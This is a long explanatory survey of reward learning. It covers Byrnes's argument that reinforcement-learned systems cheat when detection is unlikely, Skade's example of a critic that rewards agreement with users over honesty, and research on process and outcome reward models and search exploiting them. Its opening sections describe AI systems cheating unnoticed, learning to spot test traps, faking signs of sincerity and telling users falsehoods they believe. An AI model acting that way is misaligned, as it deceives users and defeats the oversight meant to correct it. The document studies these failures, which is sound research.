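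Suppose a cheat that goes unnoticed gains 1 point, one that gets caught costs 10, and honest work gains nothing extra. If p is the chance of getting caught, cheating pays on average when

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 10,

which means when p is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. A system that can recognise such cases will earn more than one that never cheats. Raising the penalty to 100 points lowers the threshold to about 1%, but the best policy still includes some cheating if any opportunities fall below it.

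Byrnes doubts that the system would settle on the simpler rule anyway, because reinforcement learning can already handle exceptions. A game-playing program can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue, and "except when nobody will notice" seems no harder to learn in principle.

Byrnes also doubts that it would help for developers to give the system fake opportunities to cheat and then punish it for taking them. He expects the system to learn from this to get better at recognising traps. Similarly, a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes will still leave if a riot kills the guards and the front door is open.

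Rohin Shah objected in the comments that AI assistants could help with the monitoring. He said, as he had about Turner's graders, that the assistants needn't be perfect if the system in training can't exploit them. In the example above, they'd have to stop the system from identifying cases where the risk is below 9%, which is demanding but much easier than catching every cheat. Shah also thought Byrnes was assuming flaws in the helpful AIs but not in the misbehaving one.

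Byrnes accepted that good assistants could stop small offences from growing steadily into large ones. He kept his conclusion because it was about what the system would want to do, whether or not it ever got the chance. He compared the system to a child who enjoys climbing trees and decides he'd like to go to outer space. It's easy to keep the child out of a rocket, but keeping him from wanting to go would mean following him around to stop every climb.

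That distinction and the argument's scope both limit what we can conclude about practical safety. Byrnes applies the argument mainly to future systems that work like the brain, and to language models only if reinforcement learning becomes the main source of their abilities. He didn't think this was true of language models in 2025, although he noted that some trained with more reinforcement learning were already lying and cheating.

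Rewards that depend on thoughts could change this calculation. Suppose the system loses 2 points for planning to cheat, whether or not anyone would notice. An unnoticed cheat then earns 1 − 2 = −1, so the system gains nothing by looking for chances to cheat unnoticed. The two motives then earn different rewards, because one of them leads to penalised thoughts.

Byrnes believes that human social instincts contain rewards of this kind, though this too is a hypothesis. In Skade's summary of the theory, imagining your friends' disapproval is unpleasant even if they are unlikely to find out what you did. The innate system reads thoughts crudely and may respond to how much you're thinking about their disapproval rather than how likely it is. This would explain why most people hesitate to lie even when they could get away with it.

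An AI developer can't yet copy this arrangement with confidence. Byrnes concedes that he hasn't explained exactly how his pessimistic argument fails when rewards depend on thoughts, either in general or in people. The argument doesn't fail for all such rewards, since he says it still applies to a reward for curiosity, which depends on the system's internal state.

One commenter raised the harder problem that a system might also fake the internal signs of sincerity, so its reward would still amount to "follow the rules unless you can get away with it." Byrnes partly agreed.

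In the example, suppose the thought reader detects plans to "steal" but misses plans to "borrow without asking". An unnoticed theft that the system thinks of as borrowing then scores 1 point again, so training will favour that way of thinking, even if the system didn't adopt the euphemism on purpose.

### How honesty loses to agreement

The problem is easier to see in Skade's chatbot, where the critic reads thoughts but the reward depends only on the reply. A reply is honest if it matches what the world model represents as true. Could the critic learn to penalise replies that don't?

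Skade thinks the critic could plausibly learn, at least for a while, to penalize any mismatch between the reply and the world model's beliefs. The world model probably makes this comparison already, because false statements affect how users respond, so the critic would only have to detect the result. This penalty would also predict reward fairly well, because people give low rewards to statements they can tell are false.

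But the world model also represents what the user believes, and probably compares the reply with that too. A penalty for contradicting the user's beliefs is about as easy to learn, and it predicts the reward better because it is also accurate when the user accepts a falsehood or rejects a truth.

Suppose the critic learns from 1,000 replies, and users reward a reply only if they believe it.

| Does the reply match the world model's beliefs? | Does it match the user's beliefs? | Number of replies | Reward |
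|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 800 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 40 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 60 | 1 |
| No | No | 100 | 0 |

If the critic could read only the world model's own beliefs, honest replies would score 0.95 on average and dishonest ones 0.38, so the critic would learn to penalise dishonesty by about 0.58.

If the critic can also read what the user believes, a penalty of 1 for contradicting the user predicts all 1,000 rewards exactly. A penalty on dishonesty then explains nothing more, so its best-fitting value falls to zero. As a result, the critic stops penalizing dishonesty once it has access to more of the system's thoughts.

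The chatbot then searches for drafts that this critic scores highly. When the user is wrong, the chatbot will keep drafting until a reply agrees with the mistake.

Better-informed users would help somewhat. If they caught half of the 60 falsehoods they had previously accepted, those replies would earn 0.5 on average, and penalising dishonesty would again improve the critic's predictions. But if the world model learned to predict which falsehoods users would catch, the critic could penalise only those, which is the same exception for undetected misbehaviour that Byrnes expects.

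Skade cautions readers against relying too heavily on the analysis, since a real critic would probably learn something messier than a single penalty. Neither he nor Byrnes tests his argument with an experiment. Still, the example shows that a critic can have an accurate measure of honesty among its inputs and give it no weight.

### What shapes the critic

A commenter on Skade's post pointed out that the world model, which has to predict what will happen, learns from the environment, while the critic learns from the reward signal.

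This matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis, a common hope about AI that different kinds of minds will arrive at many of the same concepts, such as "tree", because they reflect real structure in the world. If the hypothesis is right, an AI system's world model may well contain a good concept of honesty. The critic can use that concept, but the hypothesis gives little reason to expect the critic to assign it a high value. The commenter added that the critic has much less to learn from than the world model does, because each reward is a single number while an observation can be a whole image.

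Another reader replied that single numbers can add up to a lot of information over a long training run, especially if a capable judge assigns them by detailed criteria. The judge could be told to reward honesty, but it would have to know what the system believes to do this accurately. A judge that sees only the reply would sometimes have to guess.

Developers could instead try to influence which thoughts the critic values. Skade suggests keeping the system from learning about its rewards or modelling the people who give them. In the example, a critic did learn to penalise dishonesty when it couldn't read the user's beliefs, a restriction similar to the one that keeps Byrnes's nausea assessor from learning about sounds. But a chatbot that has to predict users' responses can hardly avoid representing what they believe, and blocking one signal may leave others that carry the same information.

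Skade also suggests teaching the critic good values early, then stopping its training before it learns to value reward itself. The example partly supports this. If the critic starts by predicting the average reward for every reply, the penalty for dishonesty at first grows 64% as fast as the penalty for contradicting the user. The dishonesty penalty shrinks to zero only with further training. A critic stopped in between would penalise dishonesty somewhat, but it would also penalise truths the user doesn't believe.

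*Human preferences as RL critic values* proposes setting the critic's values directly instead of leaving them to the reward signal. People would prompt an already trained system to think about something like human flourishing, then strengthen the critic's connections from all the concepts active at that moment. However, those concepts may include the people who wrote the prompt and what they hope to hear, and the critic would learn to value those too.

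## Does scoring each step help select better answers?

Skade's critic takes a chatbot's thoughts as input but is trained only on rewards for the chatbot's replies. When a language model writes out its reasoning, people can instead label each step and train an evaluator on those labels. The simplest way to use such an evaluator is to select among the solutions the language model writes, without changing the model's weights.

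### Where step labels come from

An outcome reward model needs one label per solution. Developers have a language model solve many problems, compare its final answers with an answer key, and train the reward model to predict which solutions reach the correct answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines a process reward model's score for a step as the model's estimate of whether that step is correct, given the question and all earlier steps. Training a model to make that estimate requires labels for individual steps, which an answer key doesn't provide.

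In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people read solutions to difficult maths problems and mark each step as positive, neutral or negative. Under the instructions, a neutral step is correct but makes no progress, so the labels distinguish correctness from progress. The labellers stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

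A cheaper method gets the labels from the language model itself. The model completes an unfinished solution several times, say 16, and the developers count how many completions reach the right answer. If 12 do, the last step of the unfinished solution gets a label of 12/16, or 0.75. The evaluator then learns to predict these fractions for new solutions.

These labels estimate how likely the model is to reach the right answer after a step, which can differ from whether the step is valid. Suppose a theatre sells 24 tickets at $15 and 10 tickets at $8, then pays $140 for its hall, leaving $300. One solution starts by adding 15 to itself 24 times. This step is valid, but the model often loses count, so only 2 of 16 completions reach 300 and the step gets a label of 0.13. Another solution starts with 24 × 15 = 350, which is wrong, but the model corrects the error in half of its completions, so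 the label is 0.5. An evaluator trained on these labels learns to score the invalid step higher. The labels also depend on which model writes the completions, since a better one would lose count less often.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, make the same distinction between labels for a step's value and labels for its correctness. Value is arguably the right thing to estimate when a search has to decide which unfinished solution to continue. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) warns that typical reward models may overlook where an incomplete solution is likely to lead. But value is a poor guide to whether a right answer rests on sound reasoning, because an invalid step gets the highest score if the model always recovers from it.

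### Turning four scores into one

To choose between whole solutions, the search needs one number for each. Here is a four-step solution to the theatre problem with a slip in it:

1. 24 × 15 = 360
2. 10 × 8 = 90
3. 360 + 90 = 450
4. 450 − 140 = 310

Only the second step is wrong, since the third and fourth follow correctly from it. Suppose a process reward model scores the steps 0.95, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. The table compares three ways of combining these scores. It also includes two correct solutions in which every step scores 0.90.

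| Solution | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, with the slip | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Four steps, correct | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Eight steps, correct | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps were, the product of the scores is the probability that every step is correct. The product penalises long solutions, as the last row shows. The minimum avoids this, but it gives a solution with one doubtful step the same score as a solution with five equally doubtful steps. Last-step scoring picks the wrong solution here because this evaluator judges each step on its own.

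Lightman and colleagues found little difference between scoring a solution by the product of its step scores and scoring it by the minimum. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, they got 78.2% of problems right with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. When they counted neutral steps as bad, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that the last step's score worked best, probably because their labels came from completions. At the last step there is nothing left to complete, so the label records only whether the final answer is right. Scoring by the last step is therefore close to outcome evaluation. Their process reward model still consistently beat an outcome reward model, perhaps because it was also trained on labels for earlier steps, which give more information about where solutions go wrong.

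### Right answers with wrong reasoning

The first thorough comparison of the two approaches found that they chose the right answer about equally often. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a 70-billion-parameter language model they had trained to imitate human solutions. The model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem. The researchers then selected one by majority vote, which takes the most common final answer and needs no evaluator, or by a vote weighted with a reward model's scores.

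Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer. If three solutions reach 300 with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and one reaches 310 with a score of 0.9, then 300 wins by 1.3 to 0.9. Ordinary best-of-n would pick 310. Voting protects against a single overrated solution, and it lowered the error rate by about one percentage point. It works only when a program can check whether two answers match, so it doesn't extend easily to essays or plans.

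To train the process reward model, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and that step and all later ones were treated as incorrect. The last column below shows the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one reasoning error, as judged by other annotators.

| Selection from 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors among right answers |
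|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Either reward model removed most of the hidden reasoning errors. The gap between their remaining error rates, 4.4% and 3.5%, is too small to mean much, because annotators checked 200 right-answer solutions per method and those rates are about nine and seven flawed solutions. The annotators also disagreed a good deal. The process reward model's rate is 6.5% if one annotator's objection is enough and 0.5% if both must object. The two models were not independent either, since the process reward model started from the outcome reward model's parameters.

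Uesato and colleagues found that an evaluator trained only on final answers could still catch bad reasoning. Its predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect this is because checking the steps was easier to learn than working out the answer independently. In maths, an invalid step seldom leads to the right answer, so they caution that the result may not hold in other domains. If manipulating users raises their satisfaction ratings, for example, a high rating is much weaker evidence of a good process.

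The scores were even more useful for deciding when not to answer. When the system withheld the 30% of answers that the process reward model scored lowest, its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. The judge in the chess engine Nous was likewise better at rejecting bad moves than at ranking decent ones.

### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

Lightman and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels. A model fine-tuned from the base version of GPT-4 generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH dataset. For each problem, they selected the highest-scoring solution and checked its final answer.

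The process reward model selected a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, and the process reward model's lead over both widened as the number of solutions grew. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The outcome reward model did worse than majority voting on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, and was ahead overall only because of the maths competition questions.

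On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the outcome reward model became slightly less accurate as it chose from more solutions, because the larger samples included wrong solutions that it overrated. The process reward model, choosing from the same solutions, did not show this decline. Among experiments with fixed models, this is some of the most direct evidence that scoring each step can make an evaluator harder to exploit.

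Besides the step labels, the two evaluators differed in how their training solutions were chosen. The outcome reward model was trained on a random sample of solutions. For most of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues repeatedly ranked new solutions with their best process reward model, sent high-scoring solutions with wrong answers to the labellers, and retrained the model on the results. The process reward model was therefore trained on its own mistakes, much as KataGo was when its developers trained it against adversaries. This may account for some of the process reward model's robustness.

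A smaller experiment separated these influences. Lightman and colleagues used the large process reward model instead of people to label solutions for smaller evaluators, much as Gao and colleagues had used a gold model. All the evaluators learned from the same randomly sampled solutions. Some received a label for each step, some a single verdict on the whole reasoning, and the rest only the result of a final-answer check. Evaluators trained on step labels were best at selecting from 500 solutions at every amount of training data. A verdict on the whole reasoning also worked better than the final-answer check, which approves a right answer even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. In a further test, choosing convincing wrong solutions for labelling made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

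Even the large evaluator made mistakes that a search could find. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. There are 30 equally likely pairs of moves. After Alice's move, Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour she moved, so ten pairs are favourable and the answer is 1/3. The solution counted only five favourable pairs, one per colour, and answered 1/6. The process reward model accepted the miscounted step.

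A process reward model's robustness may not transfer to other language models. When Snell and colleagues trained one on PRM800K and applied it to solutions by Google's PaLM 2, even best-of-n sampling exploited it easily. They suspect this happened because PaLM 2's solutions differed from the GPT-4 solutions in the dataset, so they made new labels from PaLM 2's own completions.

### When the scores steer the search

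In best-of-n, the evaluator scores solutions only after the model has finished them. A process reward model can also score unfinished solutions, which allows a search to drop bad starts early. Snell and colleagues used a common method called beam search:

1. The model writes N possible first steps.
2. The evaluator scores each of them.
3. The search keeps the best N/M and discards the rest.
4. The model writes M different next steps for each line that is left, which brings the total back to N.
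5. The cycle repeats until the solutions are complete, and the evaluator then helps select the final answer.

With N at 16 and M at 4, the search keeps four partial solutions after each step and extends each in four ways. If the scores are accurate, compute goes to extending promising partial solutions instead of finishing ones that went wrong at the first step.

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 MATH problems, with budgets of up to 256 solutions. Beam search did much better at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse. They also tried lookahead, which extends each partial solution by up to three more steps and uses the score at the end of the extension. Lookahead generally did worst for the same total amount of sampling, even though it should give more accurate scores.

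The results also depended on difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often the model solved them unaided. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On the next two, beam search stayed ahead of best-of-n. Neither method helped much on the hardest group. A plausible reason is that many ordinary samples are already right on an easy problem, so there are more right answers that a misleading score can steer the search away from. On a harder problem, the model rarely finds the right approach without guidance, so even imperfect scores can help.

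Some of the selected solutions seemed to exploit the scoring. A few ended in repetitive steps that added almost nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Steps that only restate an earlier result may have scored well because they contain little that an evaluator could fault.

Snell and colleagues chose the search method according to each question's difficulty and came close to beating best-of-n with a quarter of the samples, for example 16 instead of 64. However, they estimated difficulty from 2,048 solutions per question and didn't count the compute used to generate them.

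### Good lines that the search discards

A search that relies on early scores can lose the right answer before the final selection. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured this loss in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* by comparing beam search with repeated sampling, in which a model writes complete solutions without interference. They tested two 7-billion-parameter language models on coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was right.

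With one finished solution per problem, beam search guided by a process reward model solved over 20 percentage points more GSM8K problems than repeated sampling. With 16 solutions it was behind, and with 32 it was behind by about 5 points. On MATH, it was behind by nearly 30 points with 32 solutions. Beam search generated much more text in these tests, because it wrote eight candidate steps for every line it kept, but it still solved fewer problems with 32 solutions.

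Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a problem with each independent attempt. The evaluator guides beam search to the right answer on 80% of such problems. On the other 20%, it consistently scores a wrong first step above the correct ones, so the search discards every correct line of reasoning.

| Finished solutions | Coverage of repeated sampling | Coverage of guided search |
|---|---|---|
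| 1 | 10% | 80% |
| 4 | 34% | 80% |
| 16 | 81% | 80% |
| 32 | 97% | 80% |

Repeated sampling overtakes guided search at 16 because each new attempt starts fresh. Guided search can't recover a line it has discarded, since all its remaining solutions begin with the wrong step. Real searches keep improving slowly instead of stopping at a fixed level. But Yu and colleagues examined failed searches guided by an evaluator that predicts the final outcome, and found that 77% to 89% had discarded every usable line at some step. In the rest, the model failed to write a usable line at some step. Searches discarded every usable line more often when few candidates were usable.

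Increasing the number of candidates at each step didn't solve the problem. When Yu and colleagues kept eight lines but drew them from a larger pool, coverage stayed flat or fell. A larger pool is more likely to contain a good line, but it also contains more overrated lines that can be selected instead.

Coverage overstates how useful repeated sampling is to most users. If 1 of 32 solutions is right, the problem counts as solved, but someone still has to pick out that solution. Coverage equals accuracy only when a perfect check is available, such as a program that verifies formal proofs. Yu and colleagues also note that their step labels were noisy and some were missing, which may have weakened their process reward model. Their result therefore shows that guided search discards good solutions, but not that users should always prefer repeated sampling.

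### Trusting early scores less

Two simple changes helped Yu and colleagues' searches keep at least one usable line. One was to choose lines at random, with higher odds for higher scores, which raised the success rate of individual selections by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. This resembles the softer selection rule that Khalaf and colleagues tried with best-of-n.

The other change was to finish each partial solution once and score the complete solution. This helped most when the search ignored the partial solution's original score. Chess engines do something similar in quiescence search. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict the disappointing result Snell and colleagues got from looking ahead. They counted the extra sampling against the method and looked at most three steps ahead, whereas Yu and colleagues finished the solution and measured only whether selection improved.

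Later comparisons also favour relying less on intermediate scores. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that tree search guided by a process reward model did not outperform best-of-n, despite using considerably more computation. The scores became less reliable as solutions got longer. Methods that always extended the highest-scoring line of reasoning did worst, and Monte Carlo tree search, which used only the scores of finished solutions, had the best average rank among the tree searches.

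The interval between evaluations during a search can also vary. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) adjusted this interval to the task and gained up to 3.1% in accuracy over beam search and up to 3.6% over best-of-n, with less than half the computation. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) kept the intermediate scores but selected lines of reasoning that still looked good if those scores were somewhat wrong. This improved guided search by 17–35% on average without new training, and it beat the alternatives in 14 of 16 settings.

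### Can a formula say when to stop?

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tried to calculate how many candidates an evaluator can support. They assume that one candidate is correct and the rest are wrong, that the correct one is better by an amount Δ, and that every score contains independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The best wrong candidate gets a boost from being the luckiest of many. With n candidates, this boost is roughly σ√(2 log(n − 1)), and it exceeds Δ once n passes

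1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

If Δ equals σ, the limit is between two and three candidates. If Δ is twice σ, the limit is about 8, and if Δ is three times σ, it's about 91. A modest improvement in the evaluator could therefore allow a much wider search.

But the formula doesn't show that a wider search is worse than no search. It assumes a single correct candidate however large the pool, so every added candidate is wrong. Even at the limit of about eight candidates, selection would still pick the correct one roughly 70% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. As the noise example at the start showed, independent normal noise can't make selection worse than chance.

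Dalal and colleagues tested step-by-step scoring on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their beam search kept up to four partial solutions and extended each in up to four ways. When a process reward model guided the search, all three models did best at the widest setting, gaining 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points over an unguided solution. When the search instead favoured the solutions to which the model itself assigned the highest probability, one model stayed level and the other two lost 5.4 and 3.9 points. Those losses are at most about 1.5 standard errors, so they may be chance. The widest setting took about a week of computing for each subject and repetition, and no search went far enough to show where the process reward model stops helping.

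### Evaluators that reason before they score

Most of the process reward models above read a step and output a number. Newer ones write an analysis first, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes as thinking and then judging. For the theatre solution, one might write "10 × 8 is 80, not 90" before marking the second step as incorrect. The training examples in *ScalePRM* (2025) also give a written rationale before each step's verdict, and they end with a verdict on the whole solution.

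*GenPRM* (2025) adds a check in which the evaluator writes and runs a short program to test the step, then uses the result to judge it. Because this check doesn't rely on the evaluator's own arithmetic, it would catch 10 × 8 = 90 every time. It would help less with the coloured balls if the evaluator misunderstood the problem as the solver did, because its program could then contain the same miscount.

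Reasoning seems to improve selection. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that an evaluator that writes out long reasoning outperformed strong alternatives in both best-of-n and guided search, on science questions and programming as well as maths. Liu and colleagues conclude from existing comparisons that evaluators that write a critique typically do better than score-only evaluators built on the same language model. They also find that better reasoners tend to make better evaluators, which suggests these evaluators should improve as language models do.

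An evaluator that reasons may not need step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that trains an evaluator only on whether its verdicts about whole solutions are right. To reach those verdicts, the evaluator learns to locate errors in individual steps. Uesato and colleagues had seen a similar effect in their outcome reward model. However, earlier score-only evaluators trained on outcomes often could not reliably locate the faulty step.

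The results above show better selection at the amounts of search tested, but it is still unclear whether reasoning changes the point at which more search stops helping. Testing this directly would require giving a score-only evaluator and a reasoning evaluator the same solutions, then increasing the amount of search until each one's accuracy falls.

Reasoning should increase the best pool size somewhat. In the earlier example, where the evaluator overrated one candidate in 1,000, the best size was about 40. If reasoning made such errors ten times rarer, the best size would rise to about 300, but enlarging the pool beyond that would still make the results worse. Reasoning several times and taking a vote would help less if the same misunderstanding recurred in each analysis, just as averaging thousands of scores didn't help KataGo recognise a vulnerable ring.

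Written reasoning also uses computation that could have generated more candidates. If checking a solution takes as much computation as writing it, a compute budget that allows 200 solutions with an evaluator that uses almost no computation allows only 100 with one that writes out its reasoning. The reasoning is worth the computation if extra candidates would mostly add overrated solutions, but not if the model has yet to write a correct one.

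## How do a step evaluator's errors add up over a long chain?

Suppose a language model writes a solution of 50 steps, each with a 90% chance of being valid if the earlier ones are. An evaluator estimates each chance at 99%, which is too high by a factor of 1.1. The chance that the whole solution is valid is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, but the evaluator's scores multiply to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Because every error is in the same direction, they compound to an overestimate by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. Over ten steps, the factor would be only about 2.6.

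Errors in random directions mostly cancel. If each score is equally likely to be 1.1 times too high or 1.1 times too low, the product for a 50-step solution is usually off by less than a factor of 2. But a search that compares 10,000 equally good solutions and keeps the one with the highest product will pick one whose scores were mostly too high, and its product will usually be more than ten times too high.

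An outcome evaluator scores each solution only once, so its errors can't multiply this way. Scoring steps can still be worthwhile, because good step scores can save an enormous amount of search.

### What step scores save and what they cost

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, illustrate both sides with a toy problem. A base model writes strings by picking a, b or c at random for each letter, and a string is correct if it contains no c. The aim is to produce all correct strings equally often. At 50 letters, about one string in 640 million is correct, so a sampler that writes whole strings and throws away the bad ones needs about that many attempts to produce one correct string.

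A step evaluator can shorten this drastically. Define the value of a partial string as the chance that the base model will complete it correctly. The sampler then picks each next letter with a probability proportional to

(base model's probability of the letter) × (value of the partial string that results).

Any partial string containing a c has a value of zero, so the sampler rejects each c as soon as it appears. It finishes a correct string after drawing about 75 letters.

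Now suppose the evaluator scores every partial string ending in "a" 10% too high. No single score is off by more than 10%, but the error compounds because it affects the sampler's choice of every letter. The sampler picks "a" 1.1 times as often as "b", so a string of 50 a's becomes 117 times as likely as a string of 50 b's.

Most strings are a mixture, and the distortion is milder for them. Rohatgi and colleagues measure the distortion as the share of the sampler's output that would have to change to match the target. They prove that this share grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until it nears 100%. With a 10% error, the share is about 13% for 50 letters, 55% for 1,000 and 98% for 10,000. An evaluator that works well on short solutions may therefore be useless on long ones.

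The strings in this example are all still correct; they are just less varied. In another of their examples, quality suffers too, because each score reflects the partial solution before the latest step. All the options for the next step then get the same score, so the guidance has no effect. The score does reveal whether the previous step was a mistake, but a sampler that only moves forward can't use that information.

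The errors multiply because the scores are inconsistent with one another. Strings ending in "a" get scores that are 10% too high, while their continuations get scores that are only 5% too high on average. If each partial solution's score equalled the average score of its continuations, weighted by the base model's probabilities, the errors along the way would cancel. A 10% error could then change the odds between two finished answers by a factor of at most 1.1², or 1.21. The usual training method, which fits scores to the results of sampled completions, doesn't guarantee this consistency.

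A search that always takes the step with the highest value can fail even when the values are exact. Suppose one first step guarantees a reward of 1/512, while another has 1,024 equally likely completions, of which one earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn nothing. The second step has half the value of the first, so the search rejects it and ends up with 1/512. A sampler that chooses steps in proportion to their value takes the second step a third of the time, and exact values at later steps then guide it to the full reward. The search fails because a step's value is the average reward over the base model's completions, not the highest reward among them.

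### Going back a step

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy is to let the sampler undo steps. Their algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with backtracking), repeats the following procedure:

1. With probability 1/2, stay at the current partial solution. This is a technical device that makes the long-run behaviour easier to analyse.
2. Otherwise, choose between deleting the last step and adding a new one. Deleting has a weight equal to the current partial solution's score. Each possible new step has a weight equal to its probability under the base model times the score of the result.

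If the scores are exact, deleting the last step has the same weight as all the new steps combined, so the sampler is as likely to go back as forward. If the current partial solution scores twice as high as its continuations justify, the sampler goes back two thirds of the time.

This corrects the bias in the toy problem. The sampler moves to an overrated partial solution too often, but it also leaves too readily, by the same factor, so the two effects cancel over a long run. How often the sampler visits a finished answer then depends only on the base model's probability for that answer and on the answer's own score. The idea generalises a 1989 algorithm by Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum, which used approximate counts of a problem's solutions to sample from them.

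The main guarantee rests on two assumptions:

- The sampler can score finished answers exactly.
- The score of every partial solution is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value.

Under these assumptions, the finished answers match the target as closely as desired after a number of moves that grows roughly as H²(1 + ε)⁴, where H is the number of steps. A run may stop at an unfinished answer, so the sampler may need on the order of H runs, which brings the total to roughly H³(1 + ε)⁴ moves. For 50 steps, H³ is 125,000. The omitted constants could be large, but the total number of moves no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps.

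Under the second assumption, a partial solution that can't succeed must score exactly zero, because its true value is zero and the score must be within a fixed factor of that value. This rules out the rare errors in the earlier examples, where a bad candidate received a very high score.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee that doesn't require an exact final check. It requires the errors to be small only on average over the answers the sampler is meant to produce. The sampler then gives most good answers a reasonable share of the probability they should have, but it may need on the order of H⁵ moves, and someone still has to pick the good answers out of its output.

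In experiments on small tasks, such as balancing brackets and writing sentences without the letter e, VGB generally matched the target better or wrote more coherent text than plain guidance, but it usually needed more computation. Backtracking might also help the guided maths searches that discarded every usable line of reasoning, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Can a learner do without step labels?

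Scoring every step also costs more than scoring only the outcome. In an example from *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a compliance assistant reaches a verdict in 12 steps of legal reasoning, so process supervision requires 12 labels where outcome supervision requires one. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the extra labels may not be necessary for learning.

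Their result is easiest to see with a delivery driver who takes the north or south road to a depot, then the coast or inland road to a town. She records only her total time:

| Road to the depot | Coast road | Inland road |
|---|---|---|
| North | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| South | 7 hours | 9 hours |

She can work out from the totals that the south road adds one hour and the inland road adds two, so she can rank every route without timing any individual road. This works because every route passes through the depot, so each first leg appears with each second leg.

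Jia and colleagues do the same with rewards. From a set of n solutions with only their total rewards, the learner fits step rewards that add up to those totals. It then uses them to predict the average total reward of a new policy, meaning a new way of choosing steps. With probability 1 − δ, the error of that prediction is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / n),

where |R| is the number of reward functions that the learner considers. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy reaches some situation and takes some step there more often than the policy that produced the data.

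The theorem assumes that:

- one fixed policy produced all the solutions, independently of one another
- the true step rewards add up to the outcome, and each depends only on the current situation and the step taken
- the true reward function is among those that the learner considers
- C isn't too large.

Learning from step rewards also requires good coverage, so Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than step supervision, up to polynomial factors in H. Those factors can be large, since the amount of data the bound requires grows with H³, which is again 125,000 for 50 steps.

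For language models, the coverage assumption is the main difficulty. The current situation is the entire text so far, so two solutions that begin differently never reach the same situation. C then compares the probabilities of whole solutions. If a new policy makes each step of some 50-step solution twice as likely, C is at least 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their results to models that write one token at a time, and Rohatgi and colleagues also expect the coefficient to be impractically large for language models. So although the theorem shows that step labels aren't always necessary, it gives little assurance about written reasoning.

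The theorem concerns how much data a learner needs to predict rewards accurately for policies that the data cover, not whether step evaluation resists exploitation. A strong search tends to reach solutions that are rare in the data, where C is large and the bound allows large errors. An evaluator trained on step labels can also make large errors on these solutions.

Real step labels may also contain information that the theorem leaves out. For example, a person can mark a step as wrong even if the model later corrects it and gets the right answer.

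Jia and colleagues also show that training can favour the wrong solution if it adds up step scores, even when those scores are accurate. Suppose each step's score is the expected final mark, out of 1, after that step. A routine method scores 0.6 after each of its two steps and earns a final mark of 0.6. An unusual method scores only 0.1 after its first step, because the model usually gets the next one wrong, but the right second step raises the score to 1. The scores total 1.2 for the routine method and 1.1 for the unusual one, so training favours the routine method despite its lower final mark.

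The problem disappears if each step's score is the change in the expected mark, known as the advantage. These changes add up to the final mark minus the starting one, so the better solution gets the higher total. If the expected mark was 0.35 at the start, the routine method's total is 0.25 and the unusual method's is 0.65. Jia and colleagues prove that exact advantages preserve the best policy, whereas using the expected marks themselves can lose at least a third of the maximum reward.

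### An error that no repetition will catch

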